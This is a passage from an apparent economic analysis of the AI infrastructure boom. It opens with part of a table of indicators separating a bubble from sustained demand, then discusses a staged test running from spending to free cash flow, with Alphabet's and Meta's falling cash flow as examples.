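| Memory and chips shipped | Fall | Rise while prices fall |
| Chips already in data centres | More sit idle | Stay busy at lower rents |
| Developers' revenue | Grows more slowly | Keeps growing fast |
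| Cloud companies' commitments | They cancel or renegotiate | They order more at lower prices |
| Supplier finance | Replaces money from other investors | Becomes less important |

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives an order for checking such evidence. Spending has to become usable compute, then paid demand, then value for customers, and finally free cash flow. The risk of a bubble grows when investors price shares as if the last step will happen but most of the evidence is about the first two. Customers are paying for AI, as the developers' revenue shows, but free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta has fallen.

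Alphabet could return to positive free cash flow because its AI revenue had caught up with its spending or because it had ordered fewer chips, so positive cash flow alone would not show how long spending can keep growing. Alphabet's investors might welcome either, but NVIDIA and SK Hynix would lose sales if it ordered fewer chips.
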